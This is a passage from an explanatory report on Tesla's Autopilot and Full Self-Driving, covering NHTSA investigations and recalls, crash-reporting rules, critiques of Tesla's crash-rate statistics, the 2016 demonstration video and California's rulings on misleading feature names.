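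"Avoidable" here means that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. The crash might still have happened with Autopilot off, because the same driver might have been looking at a phone anyway. NHTSA's legal task was to decide whether a defect created an unreasonable risk to safety, so it did not have to settle whether each death would have happened without Autopilot. The important change from 2017 was that a system working as its maker intended could now count as defective if the maker could foresee that drivers would stop supervising it and did too little to prevent that.

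### The recall of December 2023

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in the last quarter of 2023, and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built with Autopilot for the US market. Tesla conceded in the filing that Autosteer's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. NHTSA later wrote that its analysis "aligns with Tesla's conclusion", which is fair for the wording of the defect but omits that Tesla disputed NHTSA's reasoning.

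The remedy was a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers turn Autosteer on and off. According to the text that Teslarati quotes, it also added checks for drivers who use Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approach traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended drivers from using Autosteer if they repeatedly failed to stay attentive. The NTSB had wanted Autosteer confined to the highways Tesla designed it for since 2017, but the update did not do this.

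NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists the reasons for the query. Cars with the update had been in 20 crashes of the kinds it was meant to prevent, none with reported injuries. Owners had to opt in to one part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not included them.

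NHTSA also ran its own tests with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the camera is covered, the car relies on the steering-wheel sensor, so the result suggests that the update had not made this fallback stricter. We can't judge from this result how well the camera worked when it could see the driver.

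The 20 crashes in the four and a half months after the recall do not show whether the remedy worked. They amount to fewer than five a month, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, when NHTSA counted 216 crashes in its three main categories. The two rates are not comparable, because the update took weeks to reach the fleet and NHTSA's early count of crashes after the recall was probably incomplete.

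By the end of 2025 Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts the cars that received the software, so it doesn't show whether their drivers now watch the road. The query was supposed to determine that, but it appears to be still open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

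### Full Self-Driving and traffic laws

Tesla recalled FSD Beta in 2022 and 2023 over how it handled traffic rules. The February 2022 recall removed a feature that let about 54,000 cars roll slowly through stop signs. The February 2023 recall covered 362,758 cars. NHTSA was concerned that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter an intersection without fully stopping at a stop sign, or drive through a yellow light without enough caution. It could also respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla again disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update.

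Some of this behaviour reappears in the inquiry NHTSA opened in October 2025, which covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. In six of the crashes, a Tesla on FSD entered a junction against a red light, in some cases after coming to a complete stop, and collided with other vehicles. Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable software fault. Tesla has since acted to correct the problem there.

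Other reports describe cars that entered oncoming lanes, crossed double-yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road. Another 11 describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight, so the February 2023 recall may not have fully solved that problem. But most of the 58 incidents are drivers' complaints, which NHTSA describes as allegations and had not verified when it opened the investigation.

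These cases raise a different supervision problem from Autopilot crashes such as the one in which a fire truck was visible for eight seconds, long enough for the driver to react. When a car waits properly at a red light and then suddenly pulls out, even a driver watching the road may have almost no time to react. NHTSA is therefore examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". If they do, better driver monitoring would not be enough to solve the problem.

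In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Press reports put the number of incidents at about 80 by then. NHTSA (2026) later extended part of the January deadline to 13 April because Tesla said it needed more time to review the volume of data. The inquiry appears to still be at the preliminary stage.

### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

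In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or dust can blind a camera, so Tesla developed software to detect when the view has degraded and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA began examining how FSD performs in such conditions.

By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the software failed to detect ordinary conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an improved version of the warning software in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might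 have affected three of the nine crashes.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars, with six more incidents to examine. Nine crashes is a small number for a fleet that size, but the true count may be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data had kept it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD on. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* counts this as one of three inquiries into FSD at the time; another concerned late crash reports.

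People also drive badly when the sun is in their eyes, but a driver who is blinded usually knows it and can slow down. Someone supervising FSD may see clearly through the windscreen while glare washes out the camera's picture, and would then have no reason to expect trouble unless the car warned them.

In its most recent list of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requests all the material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title is suggestive but proves little without the contents. The agency also asks whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. Tesla had to respond by 12 August or risk penalties of up to $139 million. NHTSA does not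 appear to have closed the analysis or obtained a recall since.

### The Standing General Order and a misleading comparison

NHTSA could not have assembled many of these cases before June 2021, when it issued the Standing General Order. The original order required companies to report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA has amended the order three times. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report those crashes, and a tow alone no longer makes a crash reportable for Level 2 systems. A fall in the number of reports after that date could therefore come from the new rules rather than safer driving.

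The order can uncover cases that would otherwise pass as ordinary accidents. In July 2025 an 82-year-old man died in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, when a Model 3 failed to stop at a junction and struck his Honda. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to Tesla's partly redacted report and found that the company had told NHTSA the system was "Verified Engaged". It is still unclear whether the system missed the sign or the driver overrode the system in the half-minute before the crash.

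The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. When NHTSA first published them in June 2022, they included 273 crashes from Tesla, which had about 830,000 cars with driver assistance on US roads, and 90 from Honda, which had about six million. Tesla's rate of 32.9 reports per 100,000 cars was 22 times Honda's rate of 1.5, but this does not show that Tesla's system was 22 times as dangerous.

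One reason is that the companies learn of crashes in different ways. A Tesla can automatically report a serious crash to the company, while most other carmakers relied mainly on customers to report them. Drivers may also use the companies' systems for very different distances. If, for example, Tesla learned of 80% of its reportable crashes and Honda of only 10%, correcting for that would shrink the 22-fold difference to less than threefold. If Tesla drivers also used their system for three times as many miles per car, the two crash rates per mile would be about equal. Nobody outside the companies knew the real values, and differences in road type and driver age could also change the result.

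Telemetry does not give Tesla a complete count, either. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla can miss even a severe crash if the car's antenna is damaged or there is no mobile signal. The agency also concluded that telemetry did "not fully account" for the difference between Tesla and other makers, so some of the gap may be real. It did not estimate how much, and relied on the details of each crash instead of the raw counts.

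A fair comparison needs the mileage figures that the NTSB called for in 2017. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, with separate totals for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answer confidential.

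## What the crash-rate statistics show

Tesla has mileage figures that outsiders lack, and since 2016 it has used them to argue that its cars crash less often with driver assistance on. Most of its published comparisons are unreliable because they mix different roads, cars or kinds of crash. The best one compares Teslas with other Teslas on the same class of road. Cars using FSD had about half as many serious crashes per mile as those driven by hand, but it is unclear how much of the difference is due to FSD.

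### One death in 130 million miles

On 30 June 2016, Tesla responded to NHTSA's inquiry into the Williston crash with a blog post, which WRAL TechWire reproduced. Tesla wrote that this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles of driving on Autopilot, compared with one every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. It also said that Autopilot, with a driver overseeing it, brought "a statistically significant improvement in safety" over manual driving.

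A single death can't support that comparison. If deaths are rare and independent of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and one observed death is compatible at the 95% level with a true average of 0.025 to 5.57 deaths over the same distance. Over 130 million miles, that is a range from one death per 5 billion miles to one per 23 million, so Autopilot could have been anywhere from about 50 times safer than the US average to four times as deadly.

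If Autopilot had exactly the average death rate, the expected number of deaths in 130 million miles would have been 1.4, and the chance of seeing one or none would have been about 60%. Tesla would have needed roughly 450 million miles with only one death to show that Autopilot beat the average.

The comparison would have been unfair even with more miles, because the national figure includes deaths on motorcycles, in old cars and on country roads, while Autopilot ran in new luxury cars and was intended for highways.

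### The disputed 40% fall

NHTSA's claim of January 2017 looked stronger because it used crashes that set off airbags, which are far more common than deaths. The agency compared the crash rates of Teslas equipped for Autopilot before and after they received Autosteer. The rate fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles, according to a passage quoted in Stanford CIS (2018). NHTSA counted all miles after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Yet after the Mountain View crash, Tesla cited the result as a government finding that Autopilot itself reduced crashes, in a statement reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autopilot Engaged Prior To Tesla Model X Crash* (2018).

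Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, sued for the data and got them in November 2018, 677 days after NHTSA published its claim. The firm's report, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), shows that many odometer readings were missing. NHTSA had counted the missing miles as zero.

| Mileage records for the car | Cars | Airbag crashes before Autosteer | Miles before (millions) | Airbag crashes after | Miles after (millions) |
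|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Readings on both sides, with a gap between | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Reading after installation only | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| No reading near installation | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

In the third and fourth rows, NHTSA counted 18 crashes before Autosteer but no miles, which inflated the "before" rate. In the second row, it left out about 58 million miles that the cars covered between the last mileage reading before Autosteer was installed and the first one after it. NHTSA calculated that the crash rate in that group fell from 1.59 to 0.71 per million miles. If all the missing miles came before Autosteer, the rate would instead have risen from 0.44 to 0.71.

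Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete data. Their rate of airbag crashes rose 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% interval around that increase is wide, from about 4% to 143%.

This increase doesn't prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The subset is only 13% of the cars and wasn't chosen at random. It also leaves out cars that were wrecked before Autosteer became available and so never received it, which makes the "before" rate too low and exaggerates the increase. Quality Control Systems also found, oddly, that cars with more miles were less likely to have had a crash in which an airbag deployed. The firm thought this might reflect errors in the data or the time damaged cars spent off the road.

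Bishop (2019), in *NHTSA claim concerning safety correlation of Tesla SW*, tried to estimate the missing mileage instead of discarding the incomplete records. Bishop concluded that Autosteer made "little or no difference" if the analysis was correct, as quoted in a reply on the same mailing list (Morgan, 2019). That seems the most reasonable reading of poor data. NHTSA itself was calling its assessment "cursory" by May 2018, and the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called it "a back of the envelope calculation" in Insurance Journal (2019).

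NHTSA could have designed a better study by using Teslas of the same models and years sold without Autopilot as a control group, but it had asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot.

### Quarterly reports and the effect of road type

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average distance driven between crashes. For the third quarter of that year, it reported one crash per 3.35 million miles with Autopilot on and one per 1.92 million without it, against a national average of one per 481,000. By the first quarter of 2025, the figures were one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.51 million without it, according to InsideEVs. Tesla relied on such figures in *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*, where it called the evidence that its systems save lives "incontrovertible".

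The biggest flaw in these reports is that people used Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile for everyone. According to Tesla's own data, Teslas driven by hand in 2025 had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 0.51 on all roads. A system that drivers used only on highways would therefore appear to make driving 2.4 times as safe as the average for all roads, even if it had no effect on safety.

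Noah Goodall, a transport engineer, adjusted Tesla's crash rates for road type and driver age in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023). Tesla did not publish its mileage by road type, so Goodall estimated it from a naturalistic driving study, which recorded ordinary people's everyday trips in the same models. Goodall adjusted for age because teenagers and the very old crash more per mile than the middle-aged and are unlikely to own many Teslas. The adjustments removed most of Autopilot's apparent advantage.

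That result is more a reason to be cautious about the raw figures than a measurement of Autopilot's safety. It assumes that drivers in the study used Autopilot on the same mix of roads as Tesla owners in general, and that the age correction is valid for owners who choose to use it.

The quarterly series is also hard to follow over time. When Autopilot was off, Tesla originally had separate categories for cars with and without active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes how Tesla revised its past reports in January 2022 to use only two categories, with Autopilot and without.

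### Full Self-Driving against the US average

Tesla's current safety page is about FSD. According to Electrek, Tesla has reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles on FSD (Supervised), compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles, a sample now large enough that chance can't explain the gap.

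Tesla's comparison with the US average is flawed because the national count includes milder crashes than the FSD count does. Tesla counts a collision in one of its own cars as major when airbags or similar restraints deploy. For the US average, it uses a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow, which it says is the closest match to its own definition. But many crashes that require a tow don't set off an airbag.

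Reuters (2026) investigated the method in May and found that the same federal data include airbag crashes, so a like-for-like comparison was possible. Tesla executives had claimed in 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation for Reuters, counting airbag crashes on both sides. He found that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went about three times as far between crashes as the average vehicle, and two other researchers checked the result. If the mismatch inflates the newer eightfold claim by a similar factor, the true ratio would be between two and three.

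Benedetti stressed that even the threefold figure does not mean FSD is three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of most brands have emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. Tesla's data give an idea of how much these differences might matter. Among Teslas driven by hand in 2025, those with active safety features had 57% fewer major collisions per mile than early Teslas without them.

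Tesla also counts a crash as an FSD crash only if the system was on at some point in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. Tesla's window leaves out some crashes in which the driver took over in a bad situation more than five seconds before impact. With a 30-second window, some crashes are counted even though they followed a routine handover. Tesla has not published how many crashes fall between the two limits, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the choice of window affects the crash rate.

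Some errors could make the comparison less favorable to Tesla than it should be. As the company points out, NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. If the federal sample misses crashes for this reason, Tesla's estimate of the US crash rate is too low. This probably matters less for crashes that trigger airbags, which are harder to leave unreported.

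Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed the method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer and prominent critic, had earlier called the November 2025 version of the page "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis".

Tesla had changed its method once before the investigation, in November 2025, when it removed Autopilot from the comparison. Autopilot miles were mostly on highways, which had raised the average, and without them the claim fell from ten times safer to seven. Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and it does not appear to have since published a rebuttal or corrected the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes. In July 2026 its annual Impact Report put the major-collision rate on FSD at one eighth of the US average, according to *特斯拉2025报告* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese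 news report. By November Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter.

The figures reached regulators as well as buyers. Tesla presented them to authorities in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's statistics, according to *US senators ask for review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' safety data* (Kirkham, 2026). In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they warn that the claims may affect how drivers use FSD. NHTSA had referred Reuters' questions about the claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment.

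### Teslas compared with Teslas

Tesla argues that the US average is only supporting evidence and that the most valid comparison is within its own fleet. This is a fair point, since the cars being compared then have the same sensors and their crashes are defined the same way. The fullest version of this comparison is in *Article 39*, a set of studies Tesla compiled to win approval for FSD in Europe. The table shows North American figures for January to October 2025. The manually driven cars all had active safety features.

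| Road class | Major collisions on FSD | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterials (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors (busy town streets) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access (residential streets) | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

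Across all roads, FSD's collision rate was 61% lower than the manual rate. But 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. If the manual drivers had driven FSD's mix of roads and kept their own crash rate on each class of road, FSD's rate would have been 49% lower than theirs. Road type therefore explains less than half of FSD's advantage in these data, whereas it explained most of Autopilot's advantage in Goodall's analysis.

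The remaining gap is too large to be due to chance, but it could still come from differences in when people use FSD. Tesla acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and writes that readers should treat the results "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Tesla is less careful on its public safety page, where it calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

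An owner might use FSD on a dry afternoon but drive manually on an icy night or at a junction where the car has hesitated before. The dangerous miles then count as manual, even though the road class is the same. Drivers often avoid using assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe, according to research cited by Reuters. For these choices to explain the whole gap in crash rates, manual miles would have to be about twice as risky as FSD miles on the same class of road. Several smaller effects could add up to a difference that large.

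The cars and owners differ too. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newest computer, Hardware 4, while the manual group includes older cars with active safety features. People who pay for FSD may also drive differently from those who don't. Comparing each owner's crashes with FSD on and off would remove many of these differences, but it would not account for when owners choose to switch it on.

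Outsiders can't check the crash counts because Tesla keeps the underlying records secret. Goodall told the Verge that FSD seemed on the surface to be "performing fairly well" but that Tesla's "past deceptions" left little reason to trust the numbers, according to The Verge Today's copy of the article, *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*.

Tesla's critics can also draw wrong conclusions if they ignore road type. The newsletter Motorhead argues that FSD became less safe in 2026, because crashes in which Teslas on driver assistance deployed their airbags rose faster than mileage. In the first nine months of the year, these crashes rose 186% from a year earlier to 414 off the highway, and 160% to 536 on it. But the share of FSD miles driven off the highway also grew, from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report, which would raise the overall crash rate even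 if the software had not changed. Without a matching figure for human drivers, the crash counts cannot support Motorhead's claim that FSD is now less safe than humans.

All these figures describe a car and its supervising driver together. If FSD starts to pull out at a red light and the driver brakes in time, the trip counts as safe. The figures could therefore show that supervised FSD is safer than driving without it, but not that unsupervised FSD would be safer than a human driver.

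### Insurance claims and a benchmark

Insurance claims provide a way to check crash rates without relying on the carmaker's telemetry, and they include many minor crashes that never trigger an airbag. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which US insurers fund, studied the Model S in 2018. According to a summary by Quality Control Systems, enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims, which cover damage to the insured person's own car. There was no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or damage to other people's property.

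This result is mixed because, if Autopilot prevented many crashes with other vehicles, claims for damage to those vehicles should have fallen too. The reduction might have come mostly from crashes involving only the Tesla, or the study might have had too few claims for damage to other vehicles to detect a modest change. Insurers know whether a car has Autopilot but not whether it was on, so the miles people drove without it dilute any effect. But a driver can't improve this figure by switching Autopilot off just before a crash, because the claim counts either way.

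In May 2026 the Model Y passed a new NHTSA benchmark for driver assistance. The benchmark covers automatic braking for pedestrians, lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention, which steers or brakes to keep the car out of an occupied lane. These features also work while a person is driving normally, and passing shows that they can respond correctly in set manoeuvres on a test track. The benchmark doesn't test whether FSD can handle a city junction or whether a driver using it stays attentive for an hour, so the result is little evidence about the failures that NHTSA has been investigating in Autopilot and FSD.

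### Data that would settle the question

Waymo, whose driverless taxis compete with Tesla's, measures safety more carefully. According to Reuters, it compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the roads they use, and counts the same kinds of crashes for both. It also works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Tesla could do much of this with data it already holds. It would need to release crashes and miles by road, weather, time of day, hardware and driver, with FSD on and off, and count crashes under both the five-second and the 30-second rule. It should also include pedestrians and cyclists struck without an airbag deploying, whom a definition of "major" based on airbags can miss.

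A randomised trial could correct for drivers' choices about when to use FSD, which even very detailed records can't fully do. Tesla could give free FSD to a random group of owners who don't have it, leave a similar group without it, and compare all crashes in the two groups, whether or not FSD was on. A crash would then count in the right group even if the driver had taken over before it.

Such a trial looks feasible. If the owners who received FSD used it for 40% of their miles and it halved their crash rate on those miles, their total crashes would fall by 20%. At the rate of major collisions in Tesla's manually driven cars, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 700 million miles in each group, or about 70,000 cars driven for a year. Tesla says it has more than three million cars on US roads. The trial would also capture any harm from drivers becoming less careful after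 months with FSD, though detecting a rise in deaths alone would take far more miles.

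## What Tesla told customers about the system's limits

Tesla has consistently told drivers, in its manuals and on the car's screen, that they must watch the road. In the same years, it sold the software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and promoted it with a video of a car that seemed to need no driver. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly predicted that full autonomy was a year or two away. California ruled in December 2025 that both names were misleading. Tesla has since stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there but has sued to overturn the ruling.

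### Warnings and forecasts side by side

Before drivers could enable Autopilot, they had to accept responsibility for the car and agree to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, according to a passage from Tesla's website quoted by the entertainment site We Got This Covered. The car then repeated this warning during the drive.

Tesla's website stated that the current features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". It also promised that an owner would only have to "get in and tell your car where to go", and the car would find its own way through city streets and complex intersections. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV accuses Tesla of falsely advertising Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features* (2022) quotes both passages.

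The table pairs warnings with promotional messages from about the same time.

| When | Warnings and admissions | Promotion and forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Manual limits Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads"; screen shows "Hold Steering Wheel" | Musk calls autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" in June; Tesla releases its self-driving video in October |
| Early 2018 | Manual warns that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle after the one ahead moves aside | Musk thinks a coast-to-coast drive is possible in "three months, six months at the outside" |
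| Early 2021 | Tesla tells the California DMV that FSD is not capable of autonomous driving | Musk is "highly confident" that the car will drive itself more reliably than a human that year |
| 2022 | Website requires "active driver supervision" | Website promises a car that needs only a destination |
| 2026 | Manual: "You are driving Model Y at all times" | Musk expects fully autonomous vehicles in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year |

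A careful reader could accept both statements in most of these pairs, because the warnings describe the car as it was and the forecasts describe a car that Musk expected later. But Tesla used the same name for the current and future versions and charged for the future one in advance. FSD cost $12,000 in August 2022, when no car on sale to the public could drive without supervision.

Musk's forecasts were also poor. In every year from 2015 to 2025, he predicted that Teslas would drive themselves within three years, usually by the end of that year or the next. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) points out that he often hedged with words such as "expect" and "hope". But in February 2019 he said without hedging that by the end of the year a Tesla would pick its owner up in a parking lot and complete the trip without intervention, and he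 added, "That is not a question mark."

Some narrower forecasts came true. Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, the month Musk had named, although with a safety monitor in each car. The same month, a Model Y drove itself about 15 miles from the factory to its buyer's home. Tesla then put the supervised version of the software back on that car.

On 19 October 2016, Tesla said that all its cars from that day on would have the hardware for full self-driving, according to The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla’s self-driving capabilities* (2023). In April 2026, Musk conceded that even cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, cannot drive unsupervised. He promised upgrades but gave no date. If the 2019 computer is inadequate, the older one in the 2016 cars was too.

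In October 2018, Tesla took the Full Self-Driving (FSD) option off its website because, Musk said, it was "causing too much confusion". Buyers may have been confused about what the cars could do, or only about which package to order. Tesla brought FSD back in 2019 under the same name.

### How Tesla made the 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through city streets and onto a highway to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto while the man in the driver's seat does nothing. It opens with "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Musk dictated that text, according to internal emails described in Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023).

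In one of those emails, which Carscoops quotes, Musk told the team that they could hard-code parts of the demonstration, writing instructions for that particular drive, and later replace them with software for customers' cars. He said he would present the video as what the car would be able to do, "not that it can do this upon receipt". The published text left out that distinction and continued, "The car is driving itself." Musk promoted the video on Twitter with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

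Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, gave the first account under oath of how the video was made, in a July 2022 deposition for the lawsuit over the Mountain View crash. He had been a senior engineer on the Autopilot team in 2016. He testified that Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, that drivers had to take control during test runs, and that the car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking itself with nobody inside. Claims Journal reported that a lawyer asked Elluswamy whether the video showed what Autopilot could do in a production car at the time, and he answered, "It does not." He said the purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

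Tesla's disengagement reports to California indicate how unreliable the software was. Carmakers that test self-driving cars there must report each time the system switches off or the test driver takes over. *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* (Stumpf, 2023) reports that Tesla drove only 550 miles in autonomous mode in 2016, 530 of them in October in the days before the video. The test drivers took over about once every 2.94 miles. If those interventions had come at random, a ten-mile drive would have had about a 3% chance of needing none. Electrek (2023) says Tesla repeated the route many times until the car completed it once without help.

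Whether the video was "staged" depends partly on the definition. A real car apparently did drive the whole route, with no hidden driver. But the video misled viewers by omitting the mapping, the interventions and the failed attempts, and by using a caption in the present tense. Viewers could not tell whether they were seeing a rare success or the car's usual performance. Fortune (2023) notes that neither Tesla nor Musk mentioned these problems in the video or in public comments. The video was still on Tesla's website in January 2023, more than six years after its release.

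Elluswamy also testified that drivers could use the steering wheel to "fool the system" into registering them as attentive. He saw no safety issue with Autopilot if drivers paid attention, which may be true, but the monitoring is meant for drivers who aren't paying attention.

### Autonowashing and the comparison with aircraft

In *Autonowashing* (2020), Liza Dixon, who studies how people interact with automated vehicles, proposed the term "autonowashing" for this kind of promotion. It means making unverified or misleading claims about how much human supervision a system needs. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", the practice of making a product look better for the environment than it is.

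The definition of autonowashing is useful because it compares a claim with something engineers can check. The name "Full Self-Driving" suggests that no supervision is necessary, but the system needs constant supervision. The 2016 video gives the same false impression. A forecast is harder to classify because it can be sincere but wrong without misdescribing the car on sale. It becomes autonowashing when it persuades owners that the remaining supervision is a formality, which is almost exactly what the caption about "legal reasons" suggested.

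The name "Autopilot" is harder to judge. Tesla defends it on the grounds that pilots also have to supervise aircraft autopilots. Musk made the comparison as early as 2013, when he said that Autopilot was "a good thing to have in planes" and that cars should have it as well. The comparison is fair in engineering terms. A basic aircraft autopilot holds a heading and an altitude while the crew watches the instruments, much as Autosteer and cruise control hold a lane and a speed.

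Pilots supervise an autopilot under very different conditions, though. They are trained to use it, and at cruising altitude they usually have time to work out what has gone wrong. The Tesla driver at Williston had ten seconds at most. Defending the name by comparison with aircraft also assumes that car buyers know what an aircraft autopilot does. Even though the comparison is accurate, someone who believes that an autopilot flies the plane alone will draw the dangerous conclusion that the car needs no supervision. Nor does the comparison justify the name "Full Self-Driving", which isn't an aviation term.

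Musk has also argued that names don't matter much. *Tesla Falsely Advertises Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Tech* (Stumpf, 2022) quotes a 2020 interview in which he called it "idiotic" to think that new owners would instantly trust a car to drive itself because of the feature's name. The Culver City driver partly fits his argument. He knew that his car did not fully drive itself and thought the name inaccurate, yet he still relied on the system while eating a bagel. Perhaps months of smooth trips influenced him more than the name did. But a name could also affect drivers without deceiving them outright, for example by making a long glance at a phone feel safer, and only experiments that vary the name can isolate that effect.

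Tesla's other main defence is that its warnings were explicit, which is true of their wording. Nobody who read the manual or the on-screen agreement could reasonably think Tesla had promised a car that already needed no driver. The defence's weakness is that some owners, like the Culver City driver, don't read the manual, while every owner knows the feature's name.

### The complaints and the law of 2022

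Courts and regulators have had to decide whether accurate small print makes up for a misleading headline. In 2020 a German judge barred Tesla from running ads that suggested its cars could already drive autonomously, or could legally do so on German roads. A higher court reversed that judgment in 2021.

California's DMV opened an investigation in May 2021 and filed two complaints on 28 July 2022. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to two statements on Tesla's website. One said that people would only need to get in and tell the car where to go. The other described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat.

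The DMV acknowledged the disclaimer on Tesla's website, but argued that it contradicted the original claims and "does not cure the violation". This approach is sensible for safety as well as law, because a reader who sees conflicting statements has to guess which to believe, and the more attractive one was in the product's name.

While the case was pending, California passed a specific rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022), which the governor approved on 13 September 2022, applies to Level 2 features on new passenger vehicles and to software updates that add them. It has two main parts:

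- Sellers must give the buyer or owner a separate notice that names the feature and clearly describes its functions and limits.
- Manufacturers and dealers may not give a feature a name, or describe it in marketing, in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous.

The law also states that complying with it does not reduce a company's liability if someone sues over a crash. Its sponsor, state senator Lena Gonzalez, wanted to stop buyers from mistaking features that need an attentive driver for full autonomy, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New California Law Regulating Semiautonomous Vehicles Effective on January 1, 2023*.

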